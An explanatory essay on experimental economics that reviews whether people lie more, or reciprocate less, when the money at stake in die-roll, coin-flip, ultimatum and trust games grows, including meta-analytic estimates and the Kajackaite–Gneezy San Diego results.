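# Whether human honesty and reciprocity erode as experimental stakes grow

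## How experimenters measure honesty and reciprocity, and what counts as high stakes

Experimental economists and psychologists study honesty and fairness by giving people a chance to gain money through bad conduct and recording what they do. A participant may roll a die in private and earn more by reporting a higher number, or may decide how much of a stranger's money to hand back. The sums are usually small, a few dollars for a few minutes of a student's time, and many participants pass up money they could have had by lying or keeping everything. Researchers find it harder to establish whether participants would do the same for a sum worth months of income.

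If someone tells the truth when a lie would pay $1, that alone shows only that their temptation threshold, the smallest gain for which they would break the rule, is above $1. *Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) distinguishes people who lie whenever lying pays, people who lie once the gain is large enough, and people who never lie for money. Someone who is honest at $1 might lie for $2, for $10,000, or for no amount.

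Standard economic theory assumes that people care only about their own money, so it predicts that someone who cannot be caught will lie as readily for a cent as for a fortune. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, note that the textbook predictions for bargaining do not depend on the amount of money either. When participants in experiments departed from these predictions, critics replied that the sums were too small for anyone to care about. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, give the intuition behind that reply, which is that many people might turn down 1 percent of ten dollars, but few would be expected to turn down 1 percent of ten million.

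### Games of division and trust

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced the ultimatum game in 1982. One player, the proposer, offers a stranger, the responder, part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer of $2 out of $10 therefore costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as the rules allowed.

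A responder who rejects a low offer gives up money to punish unfair treatment, which is a form of negative reciprocity. The proposer's behaviour is harder to interpret, because a generous offer may come from a sense of fairness or from fear of rejection. The dictator game separates these motives by making the other player accept whatever division the dictator chooses, so any gift reflects altruism, or at least a wish not to look greedy. Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games in 1994 with $5 at stake. According to Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 65 percent of ultimatum proposers offered half or more, compared with 21 percent of dictators, and 36 percent of dictators gave nothing. Much of the apparent fairness in ultimatum offers therefore comes from fear of rejection.

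In the trust game, the first player decides how much money to send to the second. The experimenter multiplies the transfer, and the second player chooses how much to return. If the first player sends $6 and the experimenter triples it, the second player holds $18 and may return all, some or none of it. Sending money requires trust, but also some tolerance of risk. Returning it is positive reciprocity, which means rewarding kind treatment at one's own expense.

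Researchers usually run these as one-shot games, in which two strangers play once and good conduct earns no later favour from that partner. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) compares the games by how much people give up of each dollar they could have taken. Dictators give up 28 cents on average and second players in trust games 38 cents, while responders in ultimatum games give up less than 16 cents. People reporting private die rolls also give up 38 cents, but this should be compared with the 50 cents that perfectly honest people would give up on average, since an ordinary die pays them about half the maximum.

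### Dice, coins and messages

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) designed the die-roll task and ran it with students in Zurich. At the end of an unrelated experiment, each student learned that a die roll would set the payment for filling in a questionnaire. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that number of Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. A franc was then worth about 80 US cents. The student rolled in private and typed the number into a computer.

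The two researchers took several steps to make lying feel safe. They stayed out of the room and invited the students to roll again as often as they liked, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing on the table did not reveal the first roll. The repeated rolls also gave students an easy excuse, because they could report a number they had rolled later, even though only the first roll counted.

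Later experimenters simplified the task. In a coin-flip task, one side pays and the other does not. In Kajackaite and Gneezy's version, reporting a 5 earns the prize and reporting any other number earns nothing, so participants cannot tell a modest lie to gain part of the prize.

Some participants may still suspect a hidden camera or a marked die. The mind game removes that worry. The participant thinks of a number from 1 to 6 without writing it down, rolls the die, and then reports "yes" if the two match. Even a film of the roll would not expose a lie, since nobody else knows which number the participant had in mind. The honest chance of winning is still one in six. *Cheating in Mind Games* (Jiang, 2013) compared two versions that differed only in the order of the steps and found that the order changed how much people cheated, although no one could enforce the order.

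In the sender-receiver game, which Gneezy introduced in 2005, the experimenter knows the truth and can identify each individual lie. Suppose option A pays the sender $5 and the receiver $6, while option B pays the sender $6 and the receiver $5. The sender knows these payoffs, but the receiver does not. The sender tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which option is better for the receiver, who then chooses. The sender's message can reflect several motives. A lie costs the receiver money if it is believed, so a truthful sender may be acting more from kindness than from honesty. The sender also has to guess whether the receiver will follow the advice, and a sender who expects not to be believed might tell the truth in order to mislead. Kajackaite and Gneezy also note that the rules of this game present a false message as a permitted move, whereas participants in a die-roll experiment are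 simply told to report the number.

*The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments, covers these tasks and the matrix task, in which people solve number puzzles, mark their own answers and report a score. Because ability varies from group to group, experimenters have to estimate the average score that honest people would report in a matrix task, whereas they know the honest average in advance for a fair die or coin.

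### How a group's reports reveal lying

In a large group, about one person in six should roll a 5, so a larger share of reported 5s suggests that some participants lied, though experimenters cannot tell which ones.

When the prize was $1, Kajackaite and Gneezy found that 25 percent of their participants reported a 5. It would be wrong to conclude that 25 percent lied, or even that the excess of about 8 percentage points is the lying rate among those who had a reason to lie. People who really rolled a 5 had nothing to gain from lying. The temptation fell on the other five-sixths, and the share of them who lied is

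(0.25 − 1/6) / (5/6) = 0.10, or 10 percent.

About 12 or 13 of the 75 people in the group should have won by chance, but about 19 claimed a win, so roughly 6 of the 62 or 63 losers misreported. If *p* is the chance of winning and *s* is the share of people who claim a win, the estimated share of losers who lied is (*s* − *p*) / (1 − *p*). For a fair coin this becomes 2*s* − 1. The formula assumes that nobody reports a loss after a win and that the dice came up close to their long-run odds.

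That last assumption is unreliable in small groups. Fair dice would produce a departure as large as the one at $1 about six times in a hundred. In *True lies*, Hugh-Jones (2019) criticised an earlier method of calculating margins of error for lying rates and offered better ones. In an example on the RDocumentation page for his software, 33 of 50 people report heads. The best estimate is that 31 percent of the group are liars, but the 95 percent interval runs from 6 to 55 percent.

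Comparing two prizes is harder still, because both groups' results contain this noise. Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo (2026) planned 250 participants per condition for *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*, a die-roll study registered in April 2026. They calculated that this would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 12 percentage points between two conditions, which corresponds to a difference of about 14 points in the share of would-be losers who lie. An experiment with 75 people at each prize can easily miss a change of that size, so a finding of "no significant effect of stakes" may mean only that the groups were small.

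The original six-number task provides more information. Only honest people have a reason to report the number that pays nothing, and they should roll it one time in six. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi therefore multiplied the 6.4 percent who reported it by six, and estimated that at most 39 percent of the students were honest. They also estimated that at most 22 percent lied to the full extent. To get this figure, they took the 35 percent who claimed the top payoff, subtracted the sixth of all students who would have earned it anyway, and multiplied the remainder by 6/5 to include liars who happened to roll the top number. Some students evidently lied but stopped short of the maximum, since 27 percent reported the second-highest payoff and honest reporting would give about 17 percent.

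To compare dice with coins, and francs with dollars, researchers use the standardized report. It applies the reasoning of the lying-rate formula to average payoffs:

standardized report = (average payoff claimed − average payoff under honesty) / (highest payoff − average payoff under honesty).

The standardized report is 0 if claims match what full honesty predicts and 1 if everyone claims the maximum. The students in Zurich claimed about 3.52 francs on average, where honest reports would have averaged 2.50 and the maximum was 5, so their standardized report was 0.41. In the game where only a 5 pays, the standardized report equals the lying rate, which is 0.10 for the $1 group.

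Abeler and colleagues score each report from −1 for the lowest payoff to +1 for the highest, and the faces of an ordinary die score −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. They adjust the scores when a draw has two outcomes that aren't equally likely. Without the adjustment, an honest group in the game where only a 5 pays would average −2/3, since five people in six would score −1 and one in six would score +1.

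The same authors warn that the measure shows how much money people passed up, not how many of them lied. Where partial lies are possible, a score of 0.4 could come from a minority who lied fully or from a larger number who each exaggerated a little. Repeated reports help distinguish individual liars from lucky participants. Abeler and colleagues note on their project's website that when a person claims to have won nearly all of many coin flips, the claim is very hard to explain by luck.

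### What counts as a high stake

The simplest measure of a stake is its nominal value, but $50 buys more in rural Indonesia than in San Diego. Adjusting for purchasing power corrects for this difference. Abeler and colleagues take the gap between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, convert it into 2015 US dollars at purchasing-power rates, and multiply by the chance that the participant is paid. But two people who can buy the same goods with a prize may differ greatly in how much they need it. Stating the stake in hours of work or as a share of monthly income better reflects how much it matters to the participant.

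The early experiments had low stakes by any of these measures. In *On expectations and the monetary stakes in ultimatum games*, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996) noted that players typically divided no more than $10. They raised the sum to $100, which is large for an experiment but modest for most American adults.

Budgets explain much of this. In the game in which only a 5 pays, with 75 participants and a prize of $10,000, paying the honest winners alone would cost about $125,000 for a single condition with no comparison group. Researchers who wanted stakes worth weeks or months of income therefore went to countries where incomes were lower. Slonim and Roth ran the ultimatum game in Slovakia with sums that Karagözoğlu and Urhan put at 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours of wages. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron (1999) ran it in Indonesia with stakes of up to three times the average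 participant's monthly expenditure.

Moving an experiment abroad to raise the stakes also changes the population. Comparing high and low stakes within one country is therefore more informative than comparing Indonesian villagers or students with Americans, which would mix the effect of money with every other difference between the groups. Karagözoğlu and Urhan also want experimenters to record each participant's income and financial needs, since the same prize can matter much more to one person than to another.

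The headline sum can also be larger than the amount that depends on any one choice. In an ultimatum game over 62.5 hours of wages, a responder who rejects an offer of a tenth of the total gives up a little over six hours' pay. In the Zurich die-roll task, the temptation to lie came from the difference between the honest and dishonest payoffs. Students could earn at most 5 francs, but one who had rolled a 4 could gain only one franc by lying.

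One way to study very large sums without paying them is to ask people what they would do, but this weakens the test because their answers have no financial consequences. Tompkinson and Bethwaite gave professional lawyers hypothetical ultimatum games over $10 and $10,000, and Straub and Murnighan used a hypothetical $1,000,000. Researchers can't reliably correct for the missing money, because its effect differs between studies. In Forsythe's experiments proposers behaved more fairly when the money was imaginary, but Gillis and Hettler, in a repeated game, found that hypothetical offers were on average lower than real ones. The problem is more basic for honesty, because people have little temptation to lie when lying earns them nothing. *Cheating, incentives, and money manipulation* (Charness, Blanco-Jimenez and colleagues, 2019) found no significant cheating on a die roll when the reports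 carried no money, and clear evidence of it when they did.

The other shortcut is to have everyone decide about a large sum but pay out for only a few randomly chosen people or decisions. A 1-in-100 chance of $1,000 is worth $10 on average. A participant who lies under this scheme is certain to feel the discomfort of lying but will probably receive nothing for it, and a responder who rejects an insulting offer will probably have given up nothing. Being honest or rejecting an unfair offer therefore means giving up less money, on average, than the advertised sum suggests. Random payment is still better evidence than imaginary money, because the choice may count.

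### Two meanings of "erode"

Honesty and reciprocity could erode in two ways as stakes grow, and either can happen without the other. A smaller share of people may comply, with more participants lying or more receivers in a trust game keeping everything. Or people may give or return a smaller proportion of the money, even if nobody abandons the norm altogether. Someone in a dictator game who gives $4 out of $10 and $200 out of $1,000 gives many more dollars at the higher stake, but the proportion falls from 40% to 20%.

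As stakes grow, the smallest offer people say they would accept can fall as a proportion while rising in dollars. In Straub and Murnighan's study, it averaged 20 percent for sums between $10 and $100, but 10.5 percent, or $105,000, for a hypothetical $1,000,000. Whether this shows a weaker insistence on fairness depends on whether fairness is measured in proportions or dollars. To separate the effect of stakes from that of proportions, Andersen and colleagues compare proportionally equal offers at different stakes, such as 20 percent of a small sum and 20 percent of a large one.

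A game's design can limit which kind of erosion it detects. When only a reported 5 pays, every lie is a full lie, so only the share of liars can change. With six payoffs, a larger prize might draw in new liars or lead existing ones to exaggerate more, and the standardized report would rise in either case.

### Norms and strategy

A garage owner may bill honestly because cheated customers do not come back. This is strategic cooperation, because honesty protects future business worth more than the gain from one false invoice. Another owner may bill honestly because she thinks overcharging is wrong, and would do so even for a tourist she will never see again. She follows an internalized norm, a rule a person follows even when it means giving something up and no one can observe, reward or punish the choice. Both owners behave the same way on small bills, but if overcharging on a single invoice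 could earn more than years of repeat business, the first would cheat and the second would not.

Experimenters use one-shot games with strangers to separate inner norms from concern about future dealings. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi argue that when people can lie safely and have no future dealings to protect, those who still hold back must be responding to preferences or social rules, possibly internalized ones. The games never separate these motives perfectly. Students may care what the experimenter thinks of them, so the researchers also ran a version in which each student took coins from an envelope and dropped the remainder, sealed, into a box by the door, so that nobody could link even the amount claimed to a name. In an ultimatum game, the proposer has a strategic reason to be generous even in a single round, because the responder can reject a low offer. Those offers are therefore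 poor evidence of an inner norm, however anonymous the players are.

Some inner reasons for honesty depend more on the setting than others. Abeler and colleagues list moral or religious conviction, the wish to think well of oneself, shared disapproval of lying, and reluctance to defy the person who asked for the information. Someone who is honest only because of that reluctance might be truthful in a university laboratory but much less truthful on an anonymous online form.

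Someone who has internalized a norm can also break it for a large enough sum. The honest garage owner might stay honest for $1,000 but cheat for $100,000, which would be consistent with the definition. Kajackaite and Gneezy offered a prize of at most $50, so their results don't show what participants would have done for $500.

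## Lying about dice and coins as the prize grows

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested whether honesty in their die-roll task depended on the small sums at stake. In another version, they tripled every payment, so the highest-paying report earned 15 francs (about $12) instead of 5. Reports did not differ significantly from those at the lower stakes.

The comparison could have missed a real change, because die rolls are noisy. On the scale from −1 to +1, the score of a single honest roll has a standard deviation of about 0.68. With 100 people at each prize, luck alone gives the difference between the two group averages a standard error of about 0.10. A change would therefore have to be about 0.27 to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. The Zurich students' standardized report was 0.41 at the ordinary stakes, so it would have to rise to about 0.68 for the increase to have that chance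 of being detected.

### Ninety studies combined

One remedy is to pool many experiments. Abeler and colleagues collected 90 studies in which people privately observed a random draw and earned money according to what they reported. Most used dice or coins, a few used balls drawn from an urn, and some were mind games. The collection leaves out sender-receiver games, matrix tasks and experiments without real money. The version published in *Econometrica* in 2019 covers 44,390 people in 47 countries, who made 270,616 reports in 429 treatments, or variants of an experiment. A little over half of the participants were students, and the others included children, bankers and nuns.

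The average standardized report was 0.234, so people passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This average counts every report equally, so someone who reported 40 coin flips counts 40 times. About a quarter of the participants made repeated reports, and simple arithmetic shows that they supplied nearly nine-tenths of the data. After adjusting for other differences, Abeler and colleagues found that reports were about 0.12 lower in repeated tasks than in tasks with a single report. When they counted each person equally, the average rose to 0.321, so people passed up about two-thirds of the possible gain. This figure probably better describes someone who faces a temptation only once.

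Both figures are far from the textbook prediction that everyone will claim the maximum. When participants flipped coins repeatedly, only 3.6 percent claimed to have won every time, and 6.7 percent claimed to have won more than 80 percent of the time.

### The effect of an extra dollar

Abeler and colleagues estimated the effect of stakes in two ways. They first compared experiments that offered different prizes, from a few cents to $10 or more. If larger prizes encourage lying, the experiments that offered them should show more of it. Across all 429 treatments, however, each extra dollar of possible gain was associated with a fall of 0.005 in the standardized report.

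They then looked only at the 11 studies in which the same researchers had tried different prizes, usually by assigning participants to them at random. In these 94 treatments, with 7,896 participants, each extra dollar *raised* the standardized report by 0.003. For a coin-flip task, the comparison across experiments implies that raising the prize by $10 would produce about five fewer liars per hundred losers, while the comparison within experiments implies about three more.

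Random assignment gives the second estimate an important advantage. If the same researchers randomly assign people to a $1 or $10 prize, the two groups should be alike in everything but the prize. Separate experiments differ in many other ways. Students, for instance, report about 0.10 higher than other people. If researchers happened to offer students larger prizes, a simple comparison would make the money appear responsible for lying that had more to do with the participants. Abeler and colleagues adjusted for student status, country, task and several other features, but could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

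The comparison across experiments has the advantage of far more data. Abeler and colleagues tested whether the smaller selection of studies could explain the change of sign. They drew 94 treatments at random from the full collection and repeated the comparison across experiments, 10,000 times in all. The estimate was above +0.003 in 28 percent of the draws, so the choice of studies alone could account for the disagreement. The negative estimate also has a standard error of 0.001 if participants in the same study count as independent, but 0.003 if the calculation allows for similarities among them, and the larger error makes the fall hard to distinguish from no effect.

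Larger prizes also did not visibly change the kind of lies people told. Abeler and colleagues divided the six-outcome experiments into four groups by prize size and found no systematic differences in the full distribution of reports. In every group, people reported the second-best outcome more often than honest rolls would produce it, so partial lying continued at the higher prizes.

Other details of the experiments mattered much more than a few extra dollars. In three studies that tested the effect of inviting people to roll several times, as Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had done, the invitation raised the standardized report by about 0.17. Each extra dollar of prize money raised it by only 0.003, so matching that increase would take a prize more than $50 larger. The extra rolls seem to have given people an excuse that reduced their honesty more than any realistic change in the prize would.

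### How high the prizes went

Abeler and colleagues describe honesty as robust to a 500-fold increase in stakes. The ratio is large mainly because the smallest prizes were around 10 cents. The largest prize, $50, came from Kajackaite and Gneezy's study. The average participant could gain at most $4.48 by lying.

The low average limits how many people can have faced a serious temptation. Since no prize was negative, fewer than one participant in four can have had $20 or more at stake, and fewer than one in ten can have had $50 or more. An American on the federal minimum wage of $7.25 earns $58 in an eight-hour day. Abeler and colleagues did not express the prizes as a share of participants' incomes, so a few prizes may have meant more to people in poorer countries. But no prize in the collection comes close to a month's pay for a typical participant in Germany, Switzerland or the United States.

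The estimates give only limited support to Abeler and colleagues' view that, because the effect per dollar is tiny, even larger incentives would be unlikely to lead everyone to claim the maximum. Extended in a straight line from the average level of lying, a rise of 0.003 per dollar would have everyone lying to the full extent at a prize of about $260, while a fall of 0.005 per dollar would almost eliminate lying at $50. Neither projection is a credible forecast. An effect too small to notice at $5 could matter a great deal at $500, and the collection has no prizes of that size to show whether the effect would continue, level off or reverse.

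In the earlier draft of the meta-analysis, based on 72 studies, Abeler and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a straight line and found that lying rose slightly with the prize and then fell slightly. Few participants can have faced the largest prizes, so the downturn is weak evidence that people become more honest when more money is at stake.

### A second review, with a similar total

Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig also published a meta-analysis in 2019, *The truth about lies*, which covers 44,050 choices. Its data overlap only in part with those in the other review, despite that review's similar total of 44,390 people. More than a third of the choices in *The truth about lies* come from sender-receiver games and matrix tasks, which Abeler and colleagues excluded. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig excluded tasks that participants did more than once. They count every experimental condition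 as an experiment, and report 565 experiments in their abstract but 558 in their main text.

The results by type of task support a much narrower claim than that people generally lie more when the prize is larger. Someone might infer the broader claim from one sentence in the abstract, which lists reward magnitude among the situational factors that dishonest behaviour depends on.

| Task | Conditions | Choices | Average standardized report | Change per extra dollar, comparing experiments | When researchers assigned prizes at random |
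|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | 165 | 9,243 | 0.51 | +1 percentage point | More lying at larger prizes |
| Coin flip | 163 | 13,879 | 0.31 | +0.46 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Die roll | 129 | 14,835 | 0.30 | About 0 | No clear effect |
| Matrix task | 101 | 6,093 | 0.17 | About 0 | No clear effect |

The averages in the table leave out experiments that reminded people of ethical rules or told them how others had behaved. The effects per dollar come from regressions that adjust for features such as the setting and the type of participant.

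For the last column, Gerlach and colleagues used 33 studies that randomly assigned people to a larger or smaller prize. They subtracted the standardized report at the lowest prize from the one at the highest and averaged the differences for each task. Only sender-receiver games, in which a lie can cost another participant money, showed a clear increase. Larger increases in the prize did not produce larger increases in lying, whether the researchers measured the change in prize in dollars or as a multiple of the smaller prize. They concluded that something other than the size of the reward probably explains the result in sender-receiver games.

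Coin flips are harder to interpret, because lying rises with the prize across experiments but not clearly when researchers assign the prizes at random. The better-paid coin-flip experiments may have differed from the others in ways the regression missed, or the randomized studies may have been too small to detect a modest effect. The contrast with dice is also less certain than it looks in the table. The standard errors are 0.17 points for coins and 0.20 for dice. If the true estimate for dice is close to zero, the difference between the two tasks is about 0.46 points with a standard error of about 0.26, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

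The reviews differ more in how they describe the numbers than in the numbers themselves. The coin-flip estimate of 0.46 percentage points per dollar is 0.0046 on Abeler and colleagues' scale, close to their own within-study estimate of 0.003. They call an effect of that size very small, which is fair for prizes of a few dollars. Gerlach and colleagues stress that the effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, and their abstract makes a stronger claim because the result in sender-receiver games is much clearer. For private reports about dice and coins, both reviews indicate that an extra $10 changes lying by a few percentage points at most, and the direction remains uncertain.

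### Later experiments

Individual experiments have not settled whether lying rises or falls as the stakes grow. In *High stakes* (2018), Rahwan and colleagues reported a little more cheating and a lot less charity when the stakes were high. In a laboratory experiment where participants reported repeatedly, with low, high and very high payoffs, lying fell at the very high level. One possible reason is that people find a large false claim more embarrassing or riskier than a small one.

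Most of the evidence in the reviews comes from young people. Students made 63 percent of the choices that Gerlach and colleagues analysed, and the median participant was 24. People who support themselves might react differently to an extra few dollars, because they either need the money more or have more of it. *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026), published in the *European Economic Review*, reports a die-roll experiment with a broader online sample in the United Kingdom. Changing the stakes again made no difference to lying. This makes it less likely that the usual result is peculiar to students, at least for prizes of the size that researchers pay online.

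Gneezy and colleagues designed their 2026 trial to vary both the size of the prize and whether the money was real. They planned to offer people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, either $1 or $10 for reporting that they rolled a 5. In two of the four groups, winners would receive the money, and in the other two, participants would only imagine it. A fifth group would be told that reporting the right number wins, with no sum mentioned. The researchers also planned to record whether participants clicked the link to the die, which would help separate people who misreported a roll from people who never rolled. The experiment was scheduled to end on 1 May 2026, but its registry entry lists no results.

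The trial is unlikely to settle whether stakes have a small effect. With an effect of 0.003 per dollar, going from $1 to $10 would raise the share of would-be losers who lie by less than 3 percentage points, and the share of people reporting a 5 by little more than 2. Both increases are far below the roughly 12-point gap the trial can reliably detect. Finding no significant difference would still rule out a large effect of a $9 increase.

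### How reliable the evidence is

The within-study estimate implies that an extra $10 changes the standardized report by 0.03. Detecting a change that small in a six-sided die task would take about 8,000 people at each prize, but the average treatment in Abeler and colleagues' collection has about 100. Even if ten experiments of that size all found no effect, they would provide little evidence against a small one. The pooled estimates deserve more weight because they combine the measurements instead of counting how many experiments found an effect.

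Pooling studies cannot correct for those that were never published. Journals tend to prefer positive results, and Abeler and colleagues expect this to exaggerate effects measured within studies, since a team that raised the prize and found no effect may not have published. By that reasoning, the true effect of an extra dollar is probably below 0.003. The comparison across experiments is less affected, because most of the researchers were studying something else and had no reason to publish or withhold their results because of the prize. The bias could also run the other way, since papers that found no stake effect may have become easier to publish once economists considered that result striking.

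Gerlach and colleagues looked for publication bias by testing whether small, imprecise studies gave more extreme results than large ones. They found substantial signs of it in most of their measures. Correcting for it lowered the estimated average amount of lying in die-roll and matrix tasks, raised it in sender-receiver games and barely changed the standardized report for coin flips. The corrections concern how much people lie at typical stakes, so they cast more doubt on the averages in the table than on the comparison between small and large prizes.

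In 2022 the three behavioural scientists who write Data Colada, a blog that scrutinizes published research, argued that the average of very different studies often has no useful meaning. This objection applies even if every study is published. An average over bankers flipping coins in an office and children rolling dice describes neither group. Similarly, an average effect of stakes near zero could mean that larger prizes change nothing, or that they increase lying in some experiments and reduce it in others. Gerlach and colleagues note that individuals may also react in opposite ways, with some more tempted by a larger reward and others more afraid of the shame.

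This objection has some statistical support. The amount of lying varied considerably between die-roll experiments, and the features that Gerlach and colleagues recorded, including the prize, explained none of that variation. Whatever did cause it might also influence how people react to money. But the objection has less force against the randomized comparisons. When the same researchers change only the prize and lying stays about the same, they learn something about that task and those people without having to average over anyone else.

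Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people's reports in dice and coin tasks correlated with their cheating outside the laboratory. But Gerlach and colleagues found that standardized reports were about 13 percentage points lower in field experiments than in laboratory ones, after adjusting for the task and other features. The correlations show that the tasks measure something about a person's honesty, but not whether the same person would resist cheating for a much larger sum.

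The literature on stakes is weakest on matrix tasks. Mazar, Amir and Ariely introduced the task in 2008, asking participants to search grids for two numbers that add up to exactly 10. They proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. On this theory a larger reward could even reduce cheating, because it is harder to take $20 dishonestly than $2 and still think well of oneself. They found no increase in cheating with larger rewards, and their paper became one of the best-known sources for the claim that dishonesty does not respond to money.

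Their paper also reported that people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat, which supported the theory. When many laboratories repeated that experiment, in results published in 2018, the reminder did not reduce cheating. The replication did not test the size of the reward, so it does not challenge the finding about money, but it removes part of the support for the theory that would explain that finding. Trust in the field suffered again in 2021, when a journal retracted a prominent 2012 paper on honesty pledges after Data Colada presented evidence that someone had fabricated its data. Mazar and Ariely were among that paper's five authors, but the retraction does not show that anything was wrong with the matrix data from 2008.

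In three-quarters of the matrix experiments that Gerlach and colleagues reviewed, the researchers led participants to believe that nobody could trace their individual performance, when in fact the researchers could. Participants who suspected this had a reason to behave well whatever the prize. In 91 percent of the matrix experiments, nobody solved every grid, so people may have held back from claiming a perfect score because it would have looked absurd, however much each grid paid. Some false reports were probably honest mistakes in counting or addition. The absence of a stake effect in matrix tasks therefore adds little to the evidence from dice and coins. That evidence does not depend on matrix tasks, because Abeler and colleagues left them out of their analysis.

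## Lying costs and the fear of being found out

A larger prize gives people more reason to lie, but it may also give them more reason to hesitate. Kajackaite and Gneezy consider two sources of hesitation. The lying cost is the loss of satisfaction a person suffers from telling a lie, even if nobody ever learns of it. Fear of exposure is the expected cost of being caught or thought a liar. On their account, a person lies when the gain is larger than the two combined:

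*g* > *C* + *γ* × *f*(*g*, *p*).

Here *g* is the money gained by lying, *C* is the lying cost, and *p* is the person's own estimate of the chance of being found out. The function *f* describes how fear grows with the gain and with that chance, and *γ* measures how strongly the person feels it. Kajackaite and Gneezy assume that each person's lying cost is the same for a $1 lie as for a $50 lie. They also assume that each extra dollar gained adds more fear than the last.

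### How the lying cost might change with the prize

Even if people were certain that nobody could catch them, lying could rise, stay flat or fall as the prize grows, depending on how the lying cost changes. The table shows what four imaginary people would do in that situation.

| Lying cost | $1 | $5 | $20 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $10 | Honest | Honest | Lies | Lies |
| 60 percent of the gain | Lies | Lies | Lies | Lies |
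| 120 percent of the gain | Honest | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| 0.1 × *g*², in dollars | Lies | Lies | Honest | Honest |

If lying has a fixed cost equivalent to $10 for someone, that person lies for any gain above $10, their temptation threshold. Thresholds differ from person to person, and a larger prize exceeds more of them. Anyone who would lie for $5 would also lie for $20, so the share of liars cannot fall as the prize grows.

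If a person's cost of lying is a constant fraction *a* of the gain *g*, that person lies when *g* > *ag*, which simplifies to *a* < 1. People with *a* below 1 therefore lie whatever the gain and everyone else stays honest, so the share of liars doesn't change as the gain grows.

If people's cost of lying grows faster than the gain, they lie less as the prize grows, which is the opposite of the effect of a fixed cost. In the table's last row, the cost is 10 cents for a $1 lie, $2.50 for a $5 lie and $40 for a $20 lie. A person with these costs lies for any gain below $10 and is honest above it.

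The self-image theory of Mazar, Amir and Ariely could explain a lying cost that grows quickly with the amount stolen, because larger thefts are harder to excuse. Kajackaite and Gneezy describe another set of matrix experiments in which the three researchers paid 10 cents, 50 cents, $2.50 or $5 per solved puzzle. Participants overstated their scores a little at the two lower rates and not at all at the two higher ones. A fast-growing lying cost would produce this pattern, although the matrix task is a weak test of stakes.

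Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also thought self-image mattered. They interpreted the partial lies in Zurich as attempts to disguise lying, and concluded that people want to see themselves as honest and not greedy. Tripling the payments made no significant difference. They suggested that the cost of lying might have grown along with the benefit, or that lying might have nothing to do with the stakes.

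A flat curve also fits a population in which nobody's lying cost changes with the prize. Suppose 10 percent of people have no lying cost and 90 percent would never lie for money. The lying rate is then 10 percent at $1, $50 and $50,000. If the 90 percent instead had a fixed lying cost of $200 each, the rate would still be 10 percent at $1 and $50, but almost everyone would lie for $1,000. A flat curve between $1 and $50 is therefore consistent with either population.

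Kajackaite and Gneezy doubted that everyone's cost of lying was either zero or unlimited, partly because of an informal poll. When they asked more than 100 people at a seminar what type they were, all but one said they would lie if the benefit outweighed the cost. The poll is weak evidence, since the audience had nothing to gain or lose from their answers and had probably just heard the theory.

### How fear could flatten the curve

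Adding fear of being found out to a fixed lying cost can make a person lie only for medium sums. Suppose the lying cost is $4 and the fear is equivalent to losing *g*²/40 dollars, where *g* is the gain from the lie. The combined cost is about $4.03 for a $1 lie, so the person stays honest. It is about $4.63 for a $5 lie and $14 for a $20 lie, both less than the gain, so the person lies. For a $50 lie it is $66.50, and the person is honest again. Without the fear, the same person would lie for $5, $20 and $50.

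Fear has this effect only if it grows fast enough with the prize. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of being caught and having to hand back the prize expects to lose a tenth of it at any stake, so the lie still becomes more tempting as the prize grows. A larger prize will put people off only if they expect a disproportionately harsher penalty or believe that the larger sum makes detection more likely. Kajackaite and Gneezy find this plausible for students, who are used to earning a few dollars in a laboratory and might wonder why anyone would offer them $50 for reporting a lucky number.

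An earlier study by Gibson and colleagues (2013) fits this explanation. Each participant played a chief executive reporting quarterly earnings. A false report always paid 1.5 Swiss francs, while a true one paid between 0.3 and 1.5 francs. As the gain from lying rose, the share who lied went from 18 to 79 percent. The researchers told participants that the false report was legal, which should have removed most of the fear of punishment. But they also used a business setting and had the same people decide at every payoff, which may have drawn attention to the changing gain.

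### The experiment in San Diego

To separate the fear of being found out from the lying cost, Kajackaite and Gneezy compared the die-roll task with the mind game, in which nobody can prove a lie. They ran the experiment with 1,200 participants at the University of California, San Diego, between January and March 2015. Each person played one of four games for a prize of $1, $5, $20 or $50, which made 16 groups of 75. The participants played at the end of another experimental session, wrote their reports on paper and collected their cash privately.

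Two of the games were the basic die-roll task, where only a 5 won, and the basic mind game, and the other two were variations on them. In the die-roll variation, participants first spent 15 minutes typing questionnaire answers into a spreadsheet for no pay. The researchers assigned this work because they expected unfair treatment to give participants an excuse to cheat. In the two-player mind game, a "yes" earned the prize for the participant and nothing for a second person, while a "no" gave the prize to the second person.

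The table gives the percentage of winning reports, with the estimated lying rate among losers in brackets. An honest group would average 16.7 percent winning reports.

| Game | $1 | $5 | $20 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic die roll | 25 (10) | 29 (15) | 33 (20) | 23 (8) |
| Die roll after unpaid typing | 32 (18) | 32 (18) | 32 (18) | 29 (15) |
| Basic mind game | 32 (18) | 47 (36) | 41 (29) | 49 (39) |
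| Two-player mind game | 28 (14) | 29 (15) | 49 (39) | 49 (39) |

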